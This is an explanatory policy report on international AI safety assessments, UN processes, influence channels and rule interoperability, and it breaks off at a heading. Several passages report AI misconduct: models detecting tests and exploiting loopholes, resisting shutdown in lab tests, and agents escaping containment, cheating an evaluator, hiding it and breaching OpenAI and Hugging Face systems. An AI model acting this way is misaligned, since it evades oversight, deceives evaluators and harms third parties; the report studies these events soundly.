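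Governments can comment on the Safety Report but have no veto. Their nominees on its advisory panel read a full draft, and the writers adopt the comments they find convincing. The published list of nominating governments includes China but not the United States, although many of the writers and senior advisers work at American universities. UK AISI, a member of the Network, provides the secretariat with Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, but has no authority over the report's conclusions.

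The UN Scientific Panel is more independent of governments. According to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, the General Assembly created it by consensus. The Assembly also appointed its members, who serve in a personal capacity. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and no other country has more than one. UN staff support the work but can't direct the science, and the UN does not approve the findings, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

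At the IPCC, government delegates must agree on every sentence of the summary for policymakers. The scientists who wrote the underlying chapters check that each change fits the evidence. A government that has approved a sentence can't easily dispute it later, but the sessions are long and give governments a chance to soften findings they dislike. At a United Nations briefing on 1 July 2026, Bengio said that people who knew this process had advised the Panel to keep science and policy completely apart. In Bengio's view, facts and preferences are different kinds of thing, and mixing them distorts the facts.

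A reporter from the news agency AFP objected that the IPCC had spent decades describing the science without getting governments to do enough. Bengio replied that the political task belongs to the Global Dialogue, and that scientists can still argue for policies elsewhere. The objection is fair, but line-by-line approval by governments wouldn't answer it, since the IPCC has always used it. Governments don't have to accept any part of either AI assessment, though, and approval would give them a text they had all accepted as accurate.

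The Panel relies on agreement among its members rather than government approval. Its other co-chair, Maria Ressa, called the preliminary report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", meaning the minimum that all 40 members could agree on. The report's disclaimer describes a weaker consensus, in which members broadly agree with the contents but need not endorse every point. They had little time to argue, since Ressa says they wrote the report in about a month and a half.

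The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has found it hard to limit itself to description. When a reporter at the briefing asked why it had not called for an international body to check models before release, Bengio answered that making recommendations was not its role. Yet the Panel wrote that AI agents represent a change that "demands action", and it described a UN-based forum for developers, governments and scientists as "one promising option". A government that disliked those passages could reasonably call them policy advice.

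### What the two reports found

Both assessments give governments reasons to be cautious about a good test result. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance before release does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice. During 2025, models also more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests, so testers could miss a dangerous ability.

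The Panel added that many tests soon become too easy to be useful for comparing good models. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

Access is a more political problem. Developers design most safety tests of their own products, and government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share. Medicines and aircraft go through independent assessment, but the Panel concluded that assurance for AI "largely depends on developer goodwill". Some technical remedies also depend on access. For example, researchers can train a classifier on a model's internal activity to predict whether the model is being honest, but outside evaluators can use this method on a closed model only if the developer gives them access to that activity.

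The preliminary report draws less on the Network's work than one might expect. The Panel warned that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data. The multilingual joint test investigated a similar question, but the Panel cited two academic papers instead. It also listed the Network, under its old name, among several forums it called "thematic, partial and ad hoc". However, it agreed with Singapore's institute that evaluators should test the whole deployed system, not just the model.

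The wording on loss of control became more urgent within five months. In February, Bengio and colleagues defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. They judged that current systems were not capable of this but were improving in relevant areas. In July, the Panel wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems were lacking and that evidence of agents violating instructions was accumulating. In laboratory tests, models had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

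These statements are compatible, because a system can disobey its users without being able to escape human control permanently. The Panel also cited a report that developers use AI to generate 75% of their new code, and warned that this could speed up progress and make future systems harder to control.

Bengio and colleagues and the Panel differ most clearly in how much they emphasize countries' ability to judge models for themselves. On this subject, the executive summary by Bengio and colleagues mainly mentions that rapid development makes it harder for institutions to build the capacity to govern AI. The Panel made it a central finding that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national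 AI strategy.

The Panel argued that a country relying on foreign models and data centres can gain access to AI while losing practical control over its safeguards. It listed possible responses, including setting up national and regional safety institutes and temporarily placing technical experts with regulators. It also suggested adapting tests to local risks, such as East African scams that use mobile money services and local languages. The Network has some experience of this, because Kenya's institute had already written fraud tasks for the joint test of agents.

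### The evidence dilemma

Both reports describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before the evidence is solid may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, AI may cause harm first. The Panel, which cites the Safety Report for the idea, put more weight on the danger of waiting.

Rapid progress in AI is part of the problem. According to one study that the Panel cited, the length of certain software tasks that leading agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, agents may be able to complete tasks about three to eight times as long by the time the next annual assessment appears. The evidence is also slightly old when an assessment is published. The Safety Report used research published before December 2025, and the Panel's figures ran to May 2026.

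Effects on society take even longer to measure. Bengio told reporters that studies of AI and employment usually take one or two years, during which the models improve. Their results also conflict. The Panel cited American research that found a relative fall of about 15% in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish research that found almost no effect. A government could reasonably treat the American result as an early warning or wait for more data.

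Governments often have to decide under uncertainty. The Panel considers AI a special case partly because some mistakes are irreversible. For instance, a developer can't recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. This is a reason to act early when a harm would be permanent and the measure, such as a temporary duty to report incidents, is easy to undo. Waiting makes more sense when the harm is reversible and a premature rule would be hard to repeal.

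Governments and developers can also decide on a response before they have the evidence. In a foreword to the Safety Report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, mentioned "if-then" commitments, which state what a developer will do if a model shows a particular dangerous ability. These commitments speed up the response, but they work only if someone runs the right test and reports the result honestly.

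Publishing reports faster would remove only some of the delay, because companies already have some of the missing evidence. Ressa told the United Nations briefing that the gaps are mostly about access and standards.

### What the first Global Dialogue did with the findings

The preliminary report went to all 193 member states, according to The National, and governments discussed it in Geneva five days after its release. The timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) lists a one-hour session for the Panel in the main hall on the first morning, right after the opening ceremony. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that more than 4,000 people attended, with representatives from 170 countries.

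Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the Panel, presented its work on governance and reliability. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported Song as saying that developing countries generally lack the capacity to assess AI, audit its safety and set standards (王 and 陈, 2026, *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*). According to the same report, Song also credited China with helping those countries through the UN. Praising one government fits poorly with the Panel's non-political mandate, though Xinhua may have added the emphasis.

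The main outcome was a summary by the Dialogue's co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who gave their own reading of the discussion. Governments did not negotiate a response to the findings. The co-chairs identified four areas of "emerging convergence". One was that AI holds great promise for development if countries build capacity and do not settle for access alone, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Another was that divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions persist. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* also lists human rights and the protection of children among the recurring themes.

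The Panel probably gave governments better evidence for a concern they already had. Governments had made capacity-building their top priority in written submissions before the Panel published anything. Most other groups had put safety first, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*. The contrast between capacity and access closely resembles a section heading in the preliminary report, which suggests that the Panel also influenced the discussion.

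Other speakers gave safety more prominence. UN Secretary-General António Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as priorities, according to IISD, and called for a pledge on child safety. General Assembly President Annalena Baerbock urged governments not to wait for a framework that all 193 members could accept. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that Baerbock, speaking at the AI for Good summit the same week, called agreement among the members "almost impossible".

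Governments can influence what the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI studies. The Panel promised to take the Dialogue's outcomes into account and offered to accept new tasks from member states. Its next annual report will inform the second Dialogue, according to its *Preliminary Report* page.

### From a security breach to a UN assessment

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI introduces its first thematic brief with a page titled *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The page describes what AI agents did in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations between May and July 2026. The agents got around restrictions on their network access, communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company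 that hosts AI models and tools. According to the page, no human directed the individual steps.

Bengio had warned of this kind of risk in February, in a session at the New Delhi summit. He singled out agents that work for long periods with access to passwords and the internet, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). His warning was a forecast, and governments had no similar real incident to compare it with.

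*OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), a 25 July entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, reports that the attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July and that OpenAI failed to notice it for days. The entry classifies the event as an incident rather than a hazard because harm had already occurred. AI software wrote the summary, which does not represent the OECD's official view.

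OpenAI disclosed the breach in July and engaged two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the agents' behaviour. The Panel combined the two companies' disclosures with METR's investigation and wider research. It published the brief on 21 September, ten weeks after the attack ended, while world leaders were gathering in New York for the General Assembly. The Panel released it unedited to meet that date.

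The Panel could move this fast because its founding resolution allows thematic briefs between annual reports and no government had to approve the text. The Panel had only partial evidence, since it depended on what the companies had made public and has no power to demand their records. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* cautioned that METR's review would be short and limited to specific questions, rather than a full investigation of the root causes.

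Its central distinction is between mistakes and misalignment. A system that fails because it lacks knowledge usually improves as it becomes more capable, but a misaligned system, whose actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions, can become worse because greater skill helps it pursue that goal. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes passages in which the Panel classed OpenAI's agents as misaligned. The agents cheated without being asked to and escaped their test environment in the process.

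The brief explains how training can produce such goals. A model in training receives a reward, usually a score, for doing well. In reward hacking, it finds a way to earn the score without doing the task as intended. In reward tampering, it interferes with the scoring itself.

The Panel concluded that OpenAI's safeguards failed at several levels, including network isolation, the handling of passwords and keys, monitoring, and response. Better security might have stopped the agents. More troublingly, the Panel also concluded that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done.

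The concern about training seems justified, because poor isolation explains how the agents got out but not why they hid the evidence. However, these agents were working on cybersecurity tasks, where success often depends on getting past barriers, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to agents trained for other work.

The Panel declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen. It did not treat this uncertainty as reassuring, because stopping this incident does not show that humans will be able to control more capable agents. It reviewed practices from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments, but made no recommendations. One option is incident reporting, and the Panel's argument for it is that AI failures can cross borders and no single company or country sees enough of them to spot every pattern.

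The brief also defines loss of control more broadly than the Safety Report does. The Panel considers control lost when humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, even if they might regain control later. OpenAI's agents arguably met that definition for a few days but never met the Safety Report's stricter one. The incident is strong evidence that agents can evade their developers' controls, but weaker evidence that they could do so permanently.

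Ten weeks is very fast for an international assessment, but the brief only partly solved the evidence dilemma. The Panel shortened the wait between an event and its analysis but could not supply the evidence before the harm occurred.

### Are two assessments too many?

Like Bengio, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf have worked on both assessments. They are members of the Panel and were senior advisers to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) and the 2026 edition. Qinghua Lu, who commented for the Panel when it released the brief, may also connect the Panel to the Network, because someone of that name contributed to the joint tests. The two are probably the same person, since the Panel's Lu is an AI safety specialist from Australia, which helped run the tests, but the match is based only on name, field and country.

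Some of the same people also contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), including Panel member Leslie Teo and Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the Safety Report. Other contributors include staff from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and from Chinese research organisations. This overlap helps results spread quickly and puts Chinese researchers in contact with institutes whose Network does not include China.

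The Panel cites the Safety Report for several of its main points, including the evidence dilemma and the claim that safety assurance depends on developers' goodwill. This makes agreement between the two assessments less informative, though a minister who reads both might think that two groups had reached the same conclusion independently. If the Safety Report is wrong about something, the Panel may repeat the error in a UN document.

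Bengio's leadership of both the Safety Report and the Panel could also narrow the range of views, or at least appear to. He has warned publicly about severe risks from AI for years, and a sceptical government might discount both assessments for that reason. The other contributors make this somewhat less of a concern. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread gradually. Kapoor was a writer of the 2026 Safety Report, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. On the Panel, Bengio is one of 40 members and co-chairs with Ressa, who is best known for work on disinformation.

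The best argument for keeping both the Safety Report and the Panel is that they serve different readers. The Safety Report gives specialists and summit governments a detailed account of risks from the most capable models. The Panel writes for every UN member, including those with little role in the summits, and covers health, farming, jobs, languages and children's rights as well as safety. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 Safety Report partly to complement the Panel, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The Panel is not allowed to assess military uses of AI.

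The Panel and the Safety Report have not kept strictly to this division. In July, the Panel named the environment, child safety and governance instruments as possible subjects for its briefs, but after the OpenAI incident it wrote its first brief on loss of control, a core subject of the Safety Report. That was a reasonable response, and it gave governments an analysis months before the next Safety Report was due. Two assessments seem worth the extra work as long as they reach different governments, but the Panel's would carry more weight as an independent assessment if it relied more on original studies, including the Network's own tests.

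## How do independent researchers and companies influence international bodies?

The UN Scientific Panel has only 40 members, but many other researchers and companies want to influence what governments do about AI. They mainly use the seven channels below, none of which requires an international body to follow the advice it receives.

| Channel | Who can use it | Main cost | What the receiving body must do |
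|---|---|---|---|
| Nomination to an expert panel | Individual experts, through an open call or a government | Months of part-time work | Choose the members |
| Written consultation | Almost anyone | Staff time | Accept submissions |
| Secondment | Organisations that can spare an expert | Usually a salary | Supervise the person |
| Event beside a summit | Groups that can host or sponsor one | Venue and travel | Nothing |
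| Unofficial scientific dialogue | Invited scientists | Travel and hosting | Nothing |
| Open letter | Anyone, though well-known signatories help | Very little | Nothing |
| Briefing by a company leader | People whom governments invite | Little money, but high-level contacts | Listen |

### Panels, consultations and secondments

Panel members have the most direct influence because they write the text or comment on drafts, but few people get a seat. The UN had about 65 candidates for every seat on its Panel. The Safety Report's advisory panel is even harder for an outsider to join. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one representative, so a researcher needed a nomination from one of them.

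UN Secretary-General António Guterres suggested a less formal route in September 2026, when he encouraged outside experts, including staff of AI companies and safety institutes, to engage with the Panel (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026). The Panel still decides what to do with anything they offer.

Written consultations are much easier to join. The UN spent six months collecting submissions to the first Global Dialogue (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Two of the four areas of agreement in the co-chairs' summary concerned capacity and unequal access, which is closer to what governments had asked for than to the other groups' emphasis on safety. But the summary covered two days of discussion, so it can't show how much influence the written submissions had.

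The UN Scientific Panel recently listed secondments, in which an employee works temporarily in another organisation, as a way to get technical experts into regulators. The closest documented international case is probably the secretariat that UK AISI and Mila provide for the Safety Report. Public documents seldom record what individual staff members changed, so outsiders can't measure their effect.

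Side events leave more of a record, but they seldom affect the official text. Bengio warned about AI agents at the New Delhi summit, yet the governments' declaration does not contain the word "safety". AI Safety Connect and AI Safety Asia, two groups active around that summit, had no demonstrable effect on the declaration either. Such events may be better suited to starting projects. For example, during the AI for Good summit in Geneva in July, a Chinese research academy launched an initiative for organisations to pool their tests and evaluation expertise.

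### Scientists from rival countries

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together Chinese and Western scientists who do not represent their governments. Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University started the dialogues in October 2023. Meetings have since taken place in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Nonprofits and universities organise the meetings, and other organisations lend them space. The Venice meeting took place in a Berggruen Institute building, according to Gardels in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

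The IDAIS meetings kept scientists in contact while their governments held no official talks on AI. According to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), the United States and China held an official AI dialogue in May 2024 and did not agree to start another until May 2026. IDAIS met three times in between. The last meeting was in London on 17–19 April 2026, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Participants warned that people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and urged governments to prepare together.

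Some of the scientists can speak to officials directly. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, they presented senior Chinese officials with a list of "red lines", things that no AI system should do. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from the organisers' side. Yao also helps lead China's AI safety institute, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

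None of this shows that IDAIS changed Chinese or American policy. Xiao, who works at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, writes in the Chinese version of the article that experts have already discussed many of the technical problems. Xiao thinks the main obstacle is now political and that progress depends on a minimum of trust between the two governments.

### The Singapore Consensus

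To get rivals to agree, Singapore's government invites researchers, company staff and officials to decide what safety research should come first, and leaves policy out of the discussion. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended the first meeting in April 2025. A planning committee of eight academics, including three who had helped found IDAIS, had prepared a draft. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the committee drew on the Safety Report and on existing research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, NIST and UK AISI. Participants then commented in writing and in person, and the final text kept the points they broadly agreed on.

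The first edition divided the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. At a second meeting in May 2026, participants from 13 countries added a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse, because incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They also set out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

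Agreement was possible partly because participants concentrated on research that rivals can share without giving up much. They compared this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but exchange safety information. As a result of this focus, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is explicitly not a policy document. It offers guidance on where to spend research money, but not on whether a government should delay the release of a model.

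International bodies have no duty to respond, but some of their staff took part as individuals. The contributors included an OECD official in 2025, a UN Development Programme official in 2026, and EU AI Office staff in both years. Their participation makes it more likely that the ideas reach their employers, but it isn't evidence that the OECD or the UN has adopted any of them.

### Open letters and the Security Council briefing

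An open letter takes little effort to send, and governments can easily ignore it. The signatories of one such letter, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, urged governments to agree on enforceable international limits by the end of 2026. Three months before that deadline, 22 political leaders endorsed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which shares some of the letter's aims. The text is not binding and specifies no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). It therefore falls well short of what the letter asked for.

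Company leaders can sometimes address governments in person. France, which held the presidency of the UN Security Council in September 2026, called a meeting on AI and international security, according to Mediafax's *AI-ul ajunge pe masa Consiliului de Securitate al ONU*. Reuters' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman to brief UN Security Council next week* (2026) reported that an OpenAI spokesperson had confirmed that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, would speak.

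On 23 September, Altman told the Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for common testing standards, better evaluation and verification, an international system for reporting serious incidents, and agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

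A third speaker, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, argued for open-source AI. OpenAI's agents had breached his company in July, and he said it had used AI to defend itself. Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council* (2026) reports his view that attacks may increasingly come from closed systems and defences from open ones. Hugging Face hosts open models, so the argument also suits its business.

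The Council was required to hear the three executives but not to act. France supported an international framework, and China asked for stronger regulation and emergency mechanisms. The United States opposed a global regulator and wanted cooperation to focus on sharing best practices. News reports of the meeting mention no decision, so the only visible result is that governments stated their positions publicly.

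### Tracing a phrase

One way to test for influence is to look for a technical group's words in later official documents. An example is "autonomous replication and adaptation", a term for an AI agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new challenges. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in 2026, used the term in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). METR's four agents could complete only the easiest of 12 tasks, but its researchers warned that these tests could not rule out the ability in the next generation of agents.

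Five months later, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative met at the AI Seoul Summit. Their *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists ways in which a model might evade human oversight, including "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission". The first four words are a technical term from safety research, and the drafters are very unlikely to have chosen them by coincidence. They may have picked up the term from a safety institute or a company rather than from METR's report.

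The origin of the rest of the phrase is less certain. Ten weeks before Seoul, the IDAIS scientists in Beijing wrote that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The shared words are some evidence of influence, but anyone writing about AI that copies itself might choose them.

The ministers also changed the substance of the scientists' proposals. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed a prohibition, backed by registration of large training runs and limits on market access for countries with weaker rules. In Seoul, ministers only recognised a severe risk and called for more data. They adopted no equivalent of the scientists' red lines on power-seeking and cyberattacks.

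They did agree to work on shared risk thresholds, for the first time, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Ministers hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit, but governments there focused mostly on other subjects. Researchers had supplied some of the terms for an international agreement but had not gotten the rules they wanted.

The origins of the September 2026 Call are harder to trace. The leaders who endorsed it wanted independent evaluators to have enough access and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The Singapore Consensus had stressed four of these ideas in July: thresholds, outside evaluation, incident reporting and verification. Singapore's prime minister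 endorsed the Call, so the Consensus may plausibly have influenced it.

However, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, written by scientists in Venice in 2024, had already proposed an international body that could set standards and use verification methods. "Standards" and "verification" are also common terms in arms control and product safety. The Call shares ideas with safety researchers, but the overlap doesn't show which group, if any, influenced it.

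Three of Amodei's four requests to the Security Council resemble parts of the Call, but the leaders had published it two days earlier, so his speech can't have caused the resemblance. Company staff may still have spoken to the drafters in private. The signatories do acknowledge a more general influence by citing warnings from both scientists and technology executives.

Technical groups also take up ideas from governments. In Seoul, ministers recognised that tests should take account of cultural and linguistic diversity. The Network ran its pilot six months later and devoted a joint exercise to language after that. In 2026, its members recommended testing in several languages, developing an idea that their own ministers had already endorsed.

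### Who gets into the room?

The largest companies have access that few researchers can match. In June 2026, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Salesforce, Meta and Mistral AI to a working lunch with G7 leaders, which Tanner and colleagues call unprecedented. In July, the UN's telecommunications agency helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google.

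Company influence could lead to capture, in which a public body serves the companies it should oversee. A developer that helps write a testing standard could favour the tests it already runs, or requirements that smaller rivals can't afford. Companies also fund research organisations that contribute to the policy debate. The Brookings Institution, which published the account by Tanner and colleagues, discloses unrestricted donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and says that donations did not influence the findings.

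However, the guest lists show only that the companies had access to leaders. The G7 leaders who had lunch with the executives adopted a declaration on protecting children online, with commitments to safety by design and age-appropriate AI. The leaders did not mention the Hiroshima reporting framework, the G7's main voluntary arrangement with these companies. The published texts don't show whether the companies gained or lost anything at the lunch.

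A few well-connected nonprofits also appear repeatedly, so a long list of organisations can represent fewer independent opinions than it seems to. Seven contributors to the 2026 Singapore Consensus list the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks from technology, as an affiliation, compared with six for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft combined. People from the institute also sat on the steering committee, the writing team and the secretariat. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories*, the list of people who signed the red lines letter, includes a programme director at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, alongside the heads of several safety nonprofits.

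The usual reply is that international bodies need developers and specialist nonprofits. Developers have the models, the internal test results and many of the engineers who understand them. The UN Scientific Panel could not have written its brief on OpenAI's agents without disclosures from OpenAI and Hugging Face. Specialist nonprofits have spent years on risks that most ministries have only recently begun to study.

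This is a good reason to ask companies for evidence, but a weaker reason to give them a say in the rules. Knowing how a model failed doesn't qualify an executive to decide how much risk the public should accept. At a Brookings discussion in July, participants complained that they could see little of companies' internal safety practices beyond published documents. They suggested distinguishing between what companies should publish and what companies should show only to institutions and evaluators. Governments would then get the information without having to give companies a say in the rules in exchange.

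### Catastrophic risks and present harms

Some critics think talk of AI escaping human control distracts governments from the companies that make it. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, made this argument about the September Call. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he said politicians were losing control of the companies, not of a technology. He argued that a global agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could already enforce existing AI and computer-crime laws. He wanted prison sentences for executives and fines in the billions for companies.

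Some evidence suggests that severe risks can displace other subjects. For instance, the UN Scientific Panel wrote its first brief on loss of control rather than on the environment or child safety. The panel had a good reason for this choice, but its members work part-time and can't study everything at once. However, the G7 declaration on children shows that governments can discuss frontier AI and still act on a more familiar harm.

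Many safety researchers answer that governments should deal with both. Bengio and Russell signed a declaration published by The Elders, a group of former political leaders, together with Kate Crawford, a prominent critic of AI's social and environmental harms. The signatories wanted AI safety to include effects on society, politics and the economy. They listed surveillance, discrimination and the water used by data centres as well as biological and nuclear risks.

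The 2026 Singapore Consensus partly puts this into practice. Besides loss of control and weapons, it covers sexual abuse images, chatbots that reinforce users' harmful beliefs, and suicides involving AI. Some of the research it proposes would help with several of these problems. For instance, filtering dangerous material out of training data could make a model less useful for making abuse images and for designing weapons.

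Spielkamp's objection is mostly about enforcement, so shared methods don't settle it. The Singapore contributors partly agree. They wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. For harms that existing methods could prevent, enforcing current law is probably faster than waiting for an international agreement. Enforcement helps less when nobody yet knows how to control a highly autonomous agent reliably, because a court can't supply the missing technique by punishing a developer.

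### Why companies can't simply agree among themselves

American antitrust law makes it risky for AI developers to agree to slow down together. It prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to release better products more slowly could count as one.

On 18 September 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). The plaintiffs want to represent subscribers across the country and argue that a coordinated slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

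The plaintiffs base most of their case on the events of 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down and improve safety, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed. They also cite a statement that senior employees of several AI companies signed in July, describing "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone and asking governments to support a global effort.

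The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to competitors deciding together to slow down. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

An older Supreme Court case supports that principle. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The AI plaintiffs still have to show an agreement. Publicly welcoming a rival's proposal is some evidence of one, but it isn't the same as promising to delay a model.

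Amodei anticipated the problem in his essay and asked the US government to mediate or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation. Neither seems likely soon. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would grant such companies an exemption, and President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

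The legal risk depends on what the companies discuss. Sharing a test method or a report of a security flaw is usually safer than agreeing on release dates, since it need not limit what anyone sells. Most of the research topics in the Singapore Consensus are in this safer category. Companies can also lobby governments jointly. American courts generally protect this, but how far that protection extends to lobbying foreign governments and international bodies is less settled. If developers want their rivals to slow down too, the safest legal route is to persuade a government to require all of them to do so.

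## How do governments make different national AI rules work together?

A government can usually enforce a compulsory safety measure only in its own market, but developers sell the same AI model in many countries. Governments therefore try to make their rules work together, a goal officials usually call interoperability. They have never agreed on what the word means. Onikepe (2024), in *Interoperability in AI Governance*, noted that it could apply to laws, risk frameworks, data or whole regulatory processes. In practice, people use it for at least four aims.

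Suppose Canada and Japan both want developers to find out whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon.

- With identical rules, both countries would pass the same text, with the same tests and deadlines. The EU does this internally, because its AI Act applies in all 27 member states.
- With equivalent rules, Canada might require tests before release while Japan requires developers to filter dangerous material out of the training data. Both governments would consider the protection about equal, but a developer selling in both countries would still have to do both.
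- With shared evidence, the developer would run one set of tests and send the same report to both regulators, who could reach opposite decisions.
- With mutual recognition, Japan would accept a Canadian certificate without repeating the tests, and Canada would do the same for Japan.

Two countries with identical laws may reject each other's test reports because they doubt each other's laboratories, while the same report may be useful to countries with very different laws.

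*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) argues against identical rules and compares the alternative, interoperability, to shipping containers. Countries have different speed limits, drive on different sides of the road and ban different goods, but a standard-size container can travel through all of them. The comparison fits the format of a test report better than its contents, because anyone can measure a container, but two institutes can run the same AI test and get different scores.

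Governments can pursue these aims through common definitions, crosswalks, common reporting, mutual recognition agreements and treaties, listed here from the weakest commitment to the strongest.

### A common definition

The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The word "infers" excludes ordinary software that only follows rules written by a programmer. The OECD added "content" when it revised the definition in 2023, after generative AI became popular.

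Lawmakers have widely copied the OECD's definition of AI, though nothing required them to. The EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's AI convention and Colorado's 2024 AI law all use nearly the same words. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary American guide, adapts the OECD's older wording from 2019. A company can therefore reuse most of its analysis of whether a product counts as AI from one country to the next.

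The definition doesn't settle which systems are dangerous or what developers must do about them. The EU and Colorado started from almost the same definition but drew up different categories of high-risk AI.

Even a precise definition can fail if nobody agrees on how to measure what it describes. In 2011, the European Commission defined a nanomaterial as one in which at least half the particles measure 1 to 100 nanometres in at least one dimension. Laboratories used different measuring techniques, so they sometimes classified the same material differently. Faveri and colleagues recount that researchers, companies and regulators then had to make the definition usable by developing validated methods and a software tool in a project called NanoDefine. AI regulators face the same problem with terms such as "dangerous capability", because two countries could adopt the same words and test for different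 things.

### Crosswalks

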